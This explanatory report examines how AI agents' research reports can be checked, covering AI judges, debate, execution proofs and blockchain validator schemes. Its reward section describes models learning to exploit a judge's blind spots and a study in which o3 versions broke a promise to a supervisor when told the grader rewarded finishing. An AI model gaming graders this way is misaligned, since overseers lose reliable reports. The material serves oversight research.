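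An AI reviewer may also agree with experts about what makes a good report without being able to predict which reports will turn out to be right. In one study, GPT-5 gave reports by professional analysts at one firm an average score of 2.84 out of 4, compared with 2.31 for the best AI agent. Yet after six months, 53% of the analysts' buy and sell recommendations had proved right, compared with 62% to 77% for the four agents. The study covered 25 companies over two quarters, so luck may explain the difference. The analysts were better than the agents at forecasting most income statement figures.

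### When a judge agrees with experts more than they agree with each other

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) report a seemingly much more favourable result in *The Alien Space of Science*. They recruited 50 people online with postgraduate degrees and relevant expertise, and each compared one pair of research reports written by an AI system. A GPT-5.5 judge agreed with individual experts on 68% of verdicts, while two experts who read the same pair agreed with each other only 58% of the time.

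A judge can achieve this without being more perceptive than the experts. Suppose that in every pair one report is more popular, and each expert independently has a 70% chance of choosing it. Two experts agree if both choose the popular report or both choose the other one:

0.7² + 0.3² = 58%

A judge that always picks the report most experts prefer agrees with each expert 70% of the time. No judge could do better in this simple model, so 68% would be close to the maximum. The judge does well because it always follows the majority, while each expert sometimes departs from it.

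The judge sided with the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs of reports. That is useful if the client wants to know what most experts would prefer, but the majority can be wrong. The evidence is also thin, with only ten pairs and five experts for each. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's 68% runs from 54% to 80%, so the true figure could be below the experts' 58%. Two of the researchers co-founded a company that sells research tools, which is another reason to want a larger independent test.

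### Why asking whether a score is reasonable gives higher figures

Some evaluations of AI judges show people a judge's score and ask whether it is reasonable. This is quicker than having them score the work themselves, but it produces much higher agreement. If a judge gives a report 7 out of 10, and five experts who have not seen that score give it 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, only one agrees exactly, so agreement is 20%.

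If the experts see the 7 and accept any score within one point of their own, the three who would have given 6, 7 or 8 accept it, and agreement rises to 60%. If seeing the 7 also pulls the other two experts one point towards it, their scores become 6 and 8, and all five accept it. The judge's agreement with the experts has then risen from 20% to 100% without any change in its score.

A suggested answer can strongly influence reviewers, as when the radiologists deferred to false AI suggestions about mammograms. A judge that gave every report a 7 could also do well on this kind of test if most of the reports deserved between 6 and 8. Experts need to record their scores before they see the judge's if the test is to show whether the judge can tell good work from bad. The evaluation should also include some clearly bad reports and give kappa as well as raw agreement.

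### Planting known failures

Researchers can also test AI judges with planted errors instead of relying on experts' opinions. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, did this with research agents' reports and records of how the agents had worked. An AI model inserted one fault into each piece, such as an unsupported claim or a misread search result, and left everything else unchanged. This produced 472 pairs of original and altered versions, and two people with graduate-level expertise confirmed that the fault appeared only in the altered version.

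Each judge scored the two versions separately and passed if it gave the original a higher score. The highest pass rates by any judge were 45.7% for faults in reasoning, 54.5% for faults in tool use and 47.5% for faults in the final report. The 14 judges included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which were recent models when the test came out in May 2026 but are no longer the strongest.

A tie counted as a failure in these figures, so a failure does not necessarily mean that the judge preferred the damaged version. A judge with a coarse scale may well give a long report 4 out of 5 both with and without one false claim. A tie is still a problem for the client, because the fault made no difference to the score.

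Changing the design helped considerably. The researchers had some judges score the relevant passage instead of the whole report, with and without a rubric. The table shows how often two of the judges scored the undamaged version of a final report higher.

| Judge | Whole report, overall score | Whole report, rubric | Passage, overall score | Passage, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.0% | 38.0% | 34.8% | 55.3% |
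| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.5% | 32.5% | 23.2% | 56.9% |

Reading a passage closely and using a rubric worked much better together than either did alone. The rubric helped less consistently when the judges assessed records of how an agent had worked, because applying each point meant tracing evidence through many steps. A report can also drift away from the client's question even though every passage is sound, and judges were better at noticing this when they read the whole report than when they read a passage closely.

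A client does not know in advance which passage contains a fault, so the judge would have to assess every passage. That costs more and creates more opportunities for false alarms. The client may also want the judge to choose the best of several drafts, but the judges picked the undamaged version less often from a group that included four to seven damaged ones than from a single pair.

### Seven hundred open problems

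An experiment with Google's Gemini shows what can happen when an AI judge has to find a few good answers among hundreds of bad ones. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng et al., 2026) describes running an agent, an early version of Aletheia, on 700 problems listed as open in Thomas Bloom's database of Erdős problems. The agent wrote its solutions in ordinary mathematical prose, and an AI verifier, also built on Gemini, decided which of them were worth showing to mathematicians.

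The verifier passed 212 answers. The mathematicians could give a clear grade to 200 of these, and found 137 fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of them answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Some of the remaining 50 relied on a loophole in the wording or an unusual reading of the notation, which made the problem trivial.

Of the graded answers, 31.5% were mathematically correct, but only 6.5% correctly answered the intended problem. The verifier missed errors in the argument in 137 answers. Another 50 had sound arguments but did not address the intended problem, a fault that only someone who knew what Erdős probably meant could find.

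For eight of the 13, the researchers found that the literature already contained a solution and the database listed the problem as open only because it had not been updated. The other five solutions appeared to be new, though in his later notes Liu credits the study with four open problems solved autonomously. Feng reports that finding out whether someone had already solved a problem was harder than checking whether the solution was correct. The researchers also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without any sign that it has done so.

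The verifier still saved the mathematicians a lot of work, because they had to read 212 answers instead of 700. But they did not grade the answers it filtered out, so nobody knows how many correct solutions it rejected. Its success rate was low partly because few of the 700 answers can have been correct.

### When the judge's score becomes a reward

Developers also use AI judges' scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. A judge's occasional random errors do little harm because they average out, but consistent errors are much more dangerous because training gradually teaches the model to exploit them.

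Suppose 10 of a model's first 100 reports are good and 90 are bad. The judge accepts 90% of the good reports. It also accepts 27 of the bad ones, because they have a feature that always fools it, such as a long list of impressive references. It rejects the other 63. In each round of training, the model learns to write the kinds of report that the judge accepted, in the same proportions.

After the first round, the ratio of good reports to bad ones is 9 to 27, so 25% are good, up from 10%. But the misleading reports always pass and the good ones pass only 90% of the time, so the share of good reports then shrinks with every round. After ten rounds the ratio is

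10 × 0.9¹⁰ : 27 ≈ 3.5 : 27

and only 11% of the reports are good, although the judge now accepts almost everything. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found a similar pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). As they trained models against an imperfect reward, true quality (which they measured with a separate, more trusted model) first rose and then fell, while the imperfect reward kept rising.

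A model may also learn something more general, which is to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect, because a model that follows the grader and a model that follows its developers behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore set the two against each other:

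1. They wrote a set of documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. A second set stated the reverse.
2. They took two copies of the same model and trained each on one set of documents.
3. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model had made an explicit promise to a supervisor and could finish only by breaking it.

If the model's behaviour doesn't depend on the grader, the two copies should break the promise about equally often. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, before any safety training. Copies of an early version broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% when they said that it rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

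The late version broke its promise nearly 87% of the time even before it was trained on the documents. Learning that the grader valued honesty changed its behaviour. This matters to anyone who relies on a judge's score, because a model that behaves well to satisfy a grader may stop when the grader is absent or cannot detect the difference.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar upward trend on average across 14 coding tests, although its strength varied by test. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests. The documents about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. These results don't establish how often finished products behave this way, because o3 is an old model and these versions lacked the safety training that OpenAI gives its released models.

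A client usually can't find out which judges a developer used to train an agent. If the client's own judge resembles one of them, the agent may score highly partly because it learned what such judges reward. An expert can read a random sample of the accepted reports to check whether their quality matches their scores.

### Debate between models

Debate is one proposal for judging work that is too difficult or too long for the judge to check alone. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested having two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Each model is rewarded only if it wins, which encourages it to expose the other's mistakes. The hope is that lies are easier to refute than to defend.

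Suppose a report contains 200 claims and the judge has time to check only one. The first model defends the report, and the second flags the revenue figure on page 12 as missing from its source. The first model can concede or dispute this, and the judge then opens the source and decides. If the second model had instead found no false claim, despite a strong incentive to look for one, that would be some evidence that the report is sound.

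Irving and colleagues supported the idea of debate with a result from the theory of computation. A judge who can only make quick checks can verify an answer that comes with a short proof, such as the factors of a large number. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle what researchers believe is a far larger class of questions, including who wins some complex games under perfect play.

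Real debaters are not perfect, and a dishonest one may succeed by presenting a long argument with a mistake that neither side can find. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to point to a faulty step, so the judge has no reason to reject the argument. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate that avoids this problem, but their proof assumes that the argument does not depend too heavily on tiny differences in the probabilities of its steps.

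Experiments on debate have had mixed results. In the study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, where debaters could quote a story hidden from the judge, debate helped both AI and human judges. AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time with debate, compared with 48% without help. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate worked better than having a single model argue for an answer that might be wrong. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information.

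Those experiments used models from 2024, and newer models may be better at both finding errors and defending them. A paper by You and colleagues describes many judges based on debate or discussion, but none of these is among the eight whose scores it compares side by side. They also warn that AI judges that discuss a case until they agree may settle on a wrong answer. Irving's version of debate is meant to prevent this by rewarding the debaters for disagreeing.

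Both experiments also used questions with known right answers, but many disputes about a research report have no such answer. If the client has not said whether fast growth matters more than steady growth, one model can make a good case for Microsoft and the other for Alphabet without either making a false claim, and the judge cannot settle the dispute by checking a source.

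## Validators in agent marketplaces

When a client hires a freelancer through an online platform, the company that runs it checks who the freelancer is, holds the payment during the work and settles disputes. Several groups of developers want AI agents to hire one another without such a company, even when neither side knows the other. In their designs, code holds the payment, and a validator judges the work or re-runs it, for a fee or with money at risk.

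Most of these designs use a blockchain, a shared record that many computers each keep a copy of, so that no single computer can rewrite it. Each participant acts through an address, a string of characters that only the holder of a matching secret key can use. Anyone can create as many addresses as they like, and an address doesn't reveal its owner. A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that can hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. The money is usually in tokens, digital units that a contract tracks. One common token, USDC, is worth one US dollar.

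A smart contract can verify a signature or count votes, but it can't determine whether a market report is any good. Someone outside the contract has to judge that, and marketplace designs differ mainly in who judges and what they can lose if they are wrong.

### One job under ERC-8183

ERC-8183 is a draft standard for paid jobs on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains. (ERC stands for Ethereum Request for Comments, a public proposal for how contracts should work.) Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, define three roles. The client pays, the provider does the work and the evaluator decides whether to accept it. Suppose a client offers $100 for the report comparing Microsoft and Alphabet. The job goes through four steps:

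1. The client creates the job with a description, a deadline and the evaluator's address. The job is now "Open".
2. The client and the provider agree on the price, and the client pays $100 into the contract, which holds it in escrow until the job ends. The job is "Funded".
3. The provider delivers the report and records its hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a single comma. The job is "Submitted".
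4. The evaluator either completes the job, in which case the contract pays the provider, or rejects it, in which case the contract refunds the client.

If the evaluator does neither by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund to the client.

The client can't withdraw the money after step 2, which protects a provider who has started work. After step 3, only the evaluator can complete or reject the job, and there is no appeal. The evaluator may be the client, an outside firm, an AI model (with the weaknesses of any AI judge) or another smart contract that checks a cryptographic proof. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can accept or reject work arbitrarily. For valuable jobs, they recommend choosing evaluators by reputation or requiring a deposit from them.

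Some details of the design favour the provider or the client. The sample code published with the standard lets the marketplace set a fee for evaluators, but pays it only when they accept the work. With a 5% fee, the evaluator of this report earns $5 for accepting it and nothing for rejecting it. The standard doesn't require this arrangement, so a marketplace could pay the same fee for either verdict. The deadline favours the client. If the evaluator misses it, the provider goes unpaid even for a good report, although the client may already have a copy.

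Rejection also ends the job. In the *ERC-8183* discussion on the Ethereum Magicians forum, one developer pointed out that a rejected provider might have succeeded with a minor revision. The two sides can open a new job, but research reports often need several rounds of changes, and each round would need its own escrow. Other participants objected that the proposal is ordinary escrow with the word "agentic" attached. A developer who had run a similar system since December 2025 reported that most of the difficulty was in building a reliable evaluator for subjective work such as research and analysis. The standard specifies when the evaluator's verdict moves the money, but not how the evaluator should judge the work.

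### When the evaluator is not independent

A later part of the *ERC-8183* discussion describes a simple fraud in which one person controls both the provider and the evaluator through two addresses. The provider submits an empty file, the evaluator marks the job complete and the contract pays out. The public record looks exactly like that of an honest job. Because the client names the evaluator, the fraudster first has to make the evaluator's address look trustworthy. In the opposite fraud, the client acts as evaluator, receives a good report, rejects it and gets the money back.

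A contract can require the provider and the evaluator to have different addresses, but it can't verify that the addresses belong to different people. One developer's solution is to draw the evaluator at random from a pool of people who have staked tokens, which they can lose for misconduct. The more they stake, the higher their chance of selection. Clients can then no longer appoint themselves as evaluators, and a dishonest provider can judge its own work only if an address it controls happens to be drawn.

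A fraudster can profit by submitting enough jobs to be chosen as the evaluator for some of them. Suppose a fraudster owns 20% of the pool's stake and submits empty files for 50 jobs worth $100 each. The fraudster can expect to evaluate ten of them and collect $1,000, even if honest evaluators reject the other 40. The scheme is profitable unless the fraudster expects to lose more than that in stake and future business. The contract can take the stake only after somebody discovers the fraud, and the public record contains little evidence of it.

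The developer's version ran on a test network, where tokens have no monetary value. New evaluators had to stake at least one token and wait about 24 hours before they could receive jobs. The trial showed that the software worked, but not whether the stakes would deter anyone.

### One request to the Validation Registry

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a separate draft standard, proposes three public registries meant to help agents find out whom to trust. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to its description, the Reputation Registry stores client feedback, and the Validation Registry stores the results of independent checks.

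Suppose agent number 22 wrote the report. Under the version of the standard published by Ethereum, the agent's owner sends the Validation Registry a request with the validator's address, the agent's number, a link to the job's inputs and outputs, and a hash of that material. The validator examines the material and responds with a whole number from 0 to 100. Some validators may use only 0 for a fail and 100 for a pass. The validator can attach a link to its evidence and can respond again later, for example to replace a provisional result with a final one. Only the validator named in the request can respond, but anyone can read the response.

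A validator's score has no fixed meaning. One validator might give a report 80 because 80% of its citations were accurate, and another because an AI judge liked its structure. The registry can average an agent's scores, but the average of these two would be hard to interpret. The agent's owner also chooses the validator, much as a company chooses its auditor, so a client has to consider who gave the score as well as the score itself.

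A validator's response does not trigger payment, because ERC-8004 leaves payment to other systems. A client could connect the two standards by naming as evaluator a smart contract that completes the job only if a particular validator responds with 80 or more. The payment would then depend entirely on that validator's method. De Rossi and colleagues allow for a single trusted agent, a committee in which a set number of members must agree, or a service that puts up a stake. They expect validators to either rerun the job or check a proof of how it ran.

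### Proving that the agent ran as claimed

Running the job again is the simplest kind of execution proof. The provider publishes a hash of the inputs and the output, and the validator repeats the work with the same model and compares the results. Each rerun costs about as much as the original, so using three validators roughly quadruples the total cost. The inputs must include a saved copy of every web page the agent read, because the live pages may have changed.

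Two runs of a language model often differ even with identical inputs. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server that processes many users' requests together may change the order depending on how busy it is. A tiny difference can change which word the model picks, which then changes the rest of the text.

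In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though the model was set to always pick the likeliest next word. When they changed the software so that other requests no longer affected the order of the arithmetic, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slowed a speed test with a smaller model from 26 seconds to 42. A validator can therefore reproduce a provider's output exactly if both use the same software on compatible machines. Otherwise the check is a review rather than a proof, because the validator has to judge whether two different reports are close enough.

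Some systems avoid most of the computation needed for checking by re-running work only when somebody objects. A developer in the *ERC-8004* discussion describes one in which the worker locks up a deposit, publishes a result and waits while anyone may challenge it. If someone does, the two sides divide the computation into eight parts, compare intermediate results to find the first part where they disagree, and repeat this on that part until they reach a single step. For a computation of 4 billion steps, eleven rounds are enough, because 8¹¹ is more than 4 billion. A smart contract can then check that step directly, and whoever was wrong loses their deposit.

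Optimistic verification takes very little extra computation when nobody cheats, but the client has to wait for the challenge period to end, and at least one honest observer has to re-run the work to notice a false result. The re-run must also match the original exactly, because a harmless rounding difference would look like a false step.

Secure hardware removes the need to run the job twice. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The processor computes a hash of the program it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. A validator checks the signature and confirms that the hash matches the promised program. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu et al., 2024) found that this protection slowed typical language model queries by less than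 7%.

The client has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. In a marketplace, the machine may belong to the provider, who has a motive to cheat. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which lets someone with physical access extract secret keys from such systems using equipment that costs under $1,000. A provider with a stolen key could sign records of runs that never took place.

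With a zero-knowledge proof, the validator trusts mathematics rather than a manufacturer. The provider's software expresses the model's computation as a huge set of equations, commits to all the intermediate values and produces a short proof that the equations hold. The validator can check the proof quickly without repeating the computation or seeing the model's private parameters. A false proof has a negligible chance of passing.

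Producing the proof takes most of the computation. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that their system took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, an agent that calls the model 1,000 times while writing a report would need about 250 hours of proving. Later systems are probably faster, but the strongest current models are also much larger. For long agent tasks, secure hardware is more practical at present, despite its weaker guarantee.

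### A perfect record of a bad report

Suppose the agent finds a blog post that gives Microsoft's revenue as $300 billion and Alphabet's as $100 billion (round numbers invented for this example). The first figure covers a year and the second covers a quarter, but the post doesn't mention this. The agent copies both figures and concludes that Microsoft is three times as large. If Alphabet's other quarters were similar, its annual revenue would be about $400 billion, which is more than Microsoft's. The agent's report could still pass every kind of execution proof.

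| Check | What it correctly confirms |
|---|---|
| Running the job again | The same model with the same saved pages produces the same report |
| Challenge to a single step | No step of the computation departs from the program |
| Secure hardware | The promised program ran on a protected processor |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The model's arithmetic is right at every step |

A validator who checks only the execution could honestly respond with 100.

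Execution proofs do prevent another kind of fraud, in which a provider charges for an expensive model and secretly runs a cheap one. They also preserve a reliable record, which would help a reviewer trace the error to the blog post. For some jobs, such as running a particular program on a particular file, an execution proof is all the client needs, because proving that the program ran correctly also proves the outcome.

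### Claims that stand unless someone objects

When the question is whether something is true and not whether a program ran, a blockchain needs an oracle, a service that supplies facts from outside. UMA is an oracle best known for settling bets on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade on future events. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, describes the sequence:

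1. Somebody claims that an event had a certain outcome and puts down a deposit.
2. Others have between two hours and two days to challenge the claim with a deposit of their own. If nobody does, the claim stands.
3. If a dispute goes to a vote, holders of UMA's token decide within 48 to 96 hours. They first submit their votes in hidden form, so that nobody can copy them, and then reveal them. Voters on the losing side forfeit part of their stake.

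Disputes are rare. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,334 disputes among 2,123,464 claims about Polymarket outcomes up to September 2026, or about 0.2%. Kota gives an older figure of about 1.5%. The two figures may not cover the same claims, and part of the difference may come from UMA's decision in August 2025 to accept Polymarket claims only from approved addresses with good records.

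A low dispute rate is not the same as a low error rate, because a false claim also stands if nobody finds it worth challenging. Suppose a challenger would gain $250 by winning a dispute and lose a $500 deposit by losing it, and that preparing the challenge takes $100 worth of time. If p is the chance of winning, a challenge is worthwhile only when

250p − 500(1 − p) > 100

which requires p to be above 80%. For a football result, the challenger can easily be that confident, and thousands of people with money on the match have a reason to check. A private research report may have only one interested reader. Even if that reader thinks the analysis is poor, they may not be 80% sure that a group of strangers will agree.

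Polymarket has had similar trouble with loosely worded questions. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a market on whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025, which drew over $200 million in trading. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that he wore no tie and the pieces did not match. The vote settled on "No", and angry traders alleged that a few large holders controlled the result. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied any manipulation. Everyone had seen the same photographs, so the dispute was about what "suit" meant, much like a dispute over what "growth" means in the client's report.

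The complaint about large holders is plausible because votes count in proportion to tokens. In March 2025, one holder reportedly used three accounts to cast about a quarter of the votes on how to settle a market about whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. The market settled as "Yes" although no deal had been signed. A quarter of the votes can't decide a question alone, so the case does not prove that one person forced the result. But a large bloc can also influence other voters when they expect to lose stake for being in the minority.

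### Paying validators for agreement

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays people for AI work such as answering prompts. It consists of markets called subnets, each for one kind of task. Validators score the workers, and the network divides newly created tokens according to the scores. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) describes a procedure called Yuma Consensus, which combines the scores by taking a median weighted by stake and reducing any score above it.

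Suppose three validators hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake, and give one agent scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. The consensus score is the highest score for which validators with at least half of the stake gave that score or higher, which is 0.5 here.

| Possible consensus score | Stake that supports it |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 40% + 35% = 75% |
| 0.4 | 100% |

The consensus is therefore 0.5, and the procedure cuts the first validator's 0.9 to 0.5. The agent's combined score is

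0.40 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.475

instead of the 0.635 it would have received without the cut. The rule prevents a validator with a minority of the stake from inflating a friend's score. But it works the same way if the first validator is the only one who read the work carefully.

The validators' pay also depends on how closely they follow the majority. Suppose the same three validators each divide a total score of 1 between two reports. Report X is sound, while report Y is polished but contains invented figures. The first validator opens the sources and gives X 0.9 and Y 0.1. The other two skim the reports and give X 0.2 and Y 0.8. These two hold 60% of the stake between them, so the consensus is 0.2 for X and 0.8 for Y.

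In a simplified version of the rule, which leaves out the smoothing of rewards over time, each validator earns in proportion to its stake multiplied by the scores that remain after the cut. The first validator keeps 0.2 for X and 0.1 for Y, a total of 0.3, while each of the others keeps the full 1. The first validator's share of the reward is

(0.40 × 0.3) / (0.40 × 0.3 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 1) = 0.12 / 0.72 ≈ 17%

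If the first validator had copied the others, its share would have been 40%. It has lost more than half of its income by being right, and most of the workers' reward still goes to the report with the invented figures.

If the second validator had also opened the sources, careful validators would have held 75% of the stake and the third would have lost money for skimming. The procedure therefore rewards accuracy as long as validators who check independently hold most of the stake. This is a reasonable assumption when checking is quick. But when checking a report takes hours and guessing what others will think of it takes no time, each validator has a reason to guess.

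Concentrated ownership weakens the assumption further. Lui and Sun analysed all 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of participants held about 90% of the stake, partly because the count includes workers, who have less need to hold stake. Among validators alone, the median was still 66%. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of participants held a majority of the stake. Validators' rewards correlated strongly with their stake (about 0.80 to 0.95), while workers' rewards correlated only weakly with their performance scores (0.10 to 0.30).

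Both researchers work for FLock.io, which, like Bittensor, builds decentralised AI. Bittensor changed how it values subnets the day after their data ends, so the figures may no longer describe the network. They still show that a few large holders can decide the verdicts in a system open to everyone.

### Fake reviewers

Clients who don't want to rely on stakes can look at an agent's reputation, as Crapis and colleagues recommend for choosing evaluators. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined all feedback in ERC-8004's Reputation Registry on three blockchains, from its launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They looked for reviewers whose addresses had received their first funds from the same source, a sign that one person may control them.

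| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback that came from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback from anyone else | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Reviewers can share a source of funds without committing fraud. Two strangers might, for example, withdraw their first tokens from the same exchange, so some of the flagged reviewers may be genuine. But the researchers also found that the largest groups moved systematically from agent to agent, reusing the same scores and labels, which looks much more like automated posting than independent opinion. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of the feedback came with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. A separate study, *A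 dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026), found that a single address had written 65.8% of the feedback on the first 10,000 agents.

Faking a reputation is easy because the registry's only restriction on reviewers is that an agent's owner or authorised operator can't rate it, and either of them can create a new address. A single rating can also be almost any number, positive or negative. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552 of them, with an average of 99.9. One more rating of about −155,000 would bring the average down to

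(1,552 × 99.9 − 155,045) / 1,553 ≈ 0

Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median instead of an average, limiting each reviewer's influence, and requiring evidence of a real transaction. They also suggest that influencing a score should cost more when more money depends on it. Fraudsters could still pay themselves for imaginary jobs, but requiring proof of payment would make each fake rating more expensive, especially if the marketplace took a commission.

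Independent validation could have provided better evidence than these ratings, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of the Validation Registry on any of the three main networks by 13 May 2026. In April, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed it as running only on test networks while a working group finished the procedure for secure hardware. The project's June deployment on another blockchain consisted of the identity and reputation registries, according to 0G Labs (2026). Developers can therefore try validation requests on test networks, but there is no record of real use from which to estimate how often validators err.

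The number of registered agents has grown quickly. Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 on the three blockchains in May, and the monitoring site ASPERN showed 941,317 registrations in October, though it may cover more networks. Only 22% of those registrations had a readable description. The site also listed 412,718 jobs between agents on Base and about $1.0 million in total payments between agents. If both figures cover the same jobs, the average payment was about $2.40, too little to pay for much expert review.

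ERC-8004 does not promise a finished system of trust. It acknowledges that fake identities can inflate an agent's reputation, and says the protocol's contribution is to make signals public in a common format. It leaves rewards and penalties for validators to whoever builds the validation services, and says others are expected to develop ways of rating reviewers. This division of work is sensible, since a translation and a medical diagnosis need different checks, and a public record makes it possible to detect fraud. Xiong and colleagues could trace the suspicious reviewers only because the feedback and payments were public.

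The reply answers a criticism of the standard but doesn't help a client who has to choose an agent now. Xiong and colleagues observe that the expected systems for rating reviewers don't exist yet. Until they do, the registry lets a client ignore the overall average and count only feedback from addresses whose owners they know, but then the client again needs someone to vouch for the agent.

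## Combining checks and deciding how much to check

Suppose the client's full comparison of Microsoft and Alphabet contains 40 factual claims, a calculation of each company's revenue in five years and a recommendation to buy Microsoft shares. A program can redo the calculation but can't judge the recommendation, and an expert who could judge everything might need days. The client can save much of that time by splitting the report and using the quickest check that can determine whether each part is right.

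| Part of the report | Check | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The calculation | A program redoes the arithmetic | Whether the inputs are true and the method makes sense |
| Claims that state a figure or quote a passage | A program finds it in the cited source, and a reader confirms that it means the same thing there | Whether the source is right |
| Claims that interpret or compare | A person or an AI model reads several sources | Anything those sources don't cover |
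| The recommendation | An expert who knows what the client wants reads the argument | Whether the investment will pay off |

### Working back from the recommendation

Say the report puts Microsoft's revenue at $300 billion, growing by 15% a year, and Alphabet's at $400 billion, growing by 12% (all invented figures). The projections, in billions of dollars, are

300 × 1.15⁵ ≈ 603 and 400 × 1.12⁵ ≈ 705

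A program can prove that the arithmetic is right, but not that either growth rate will last five years. The recommendation depends on Microsoft growing faster, so the two growth rates matter far more than most of the other claims. If Alphabet is really growing by 16%, the recommendation is no longer supported, while a wrong founding date wouldn't affect it. The client should check every claim that could overturn the recommendation and can check the rest less thoroughly.

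Finding a claim in its cited source isn't enough to verify it. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) points out that the source may be outdated or disputed, and that many claims in research reports cite nothing. It presents an AI agent that searches the wider literature for each claim and questions the documents it finds. Running on GPT-4.1, the agent judged 83.4% of 621 claims correctly, at $1.16 per claim. The best of the older tools, which match claims against search snippets, judged 58.5% correctly. Checking ten related claims at a time cut the agent's cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered its accuracy to 76.3%.

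The published figures imply that the more expensive version accepted between a fifth and a quarter of unsupported claims and rejected about 12% of supported ones. If four of the client's 40 claims are false, it would flag about three of them and about four true ones, for $46 in total. A person could then read seven claims instead of 40, but would probably not see one of the false ones.

### What splitting misses

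A report can pass every one of these claim checks and still leave out something essential. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, a 2025 paper on scoring long answers, compares normal answers with ones that lack key information. A standard score based on the share of correct claims was about the same for both.

AI judges also tend to miss omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took accurate notes of medical consultations and made flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. Judges that had the transcript scored each version. Across eight designs, they scored the flawed copy lower in 79–94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50–63% when a fact had been removed, where guessing would give 50%.

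Rewording the instructions or having the judges vote did not help much. Judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones, so it still missed most omissions. People may do better, since physicians in an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite caught omissions about as often as other errors.

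For a research report, which has no transcript to draw the list from, the client can write down what the report must cover before reading it, or have a second agent make the list without seeing the report. A checker can then look for each item, but won't notice anything missing from both the list and the report.

True claims can also add up to a false conclusion. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) presents misleading summaries of books and television episodes in which the individual claims are correct but the overall story is wrong. In the client's report, it may be true that Microsoft's revenue grew by 15% and that Microsoft bought a large company that year. If the purchase explains most of the growth, the recommendation doesn't follow. One way to test the reasoning is to give a fresh reviewer the verified claims without the recommendation and ask what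 conclusion the claims support.

### Sampling the claims

If an expert has time for only ten of the 40 claims, the client can choose them at random. Suppose four claims are false and the expert never makes a mistake. The sample misses all four only if they all fall among the 30 unchecked claims. The first has a 30/40 chance of being there. If it is, 29 of the other 39 places are also unchecked, so the second has a 29/39 chance, and so on:

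30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37 ≈ 0.30

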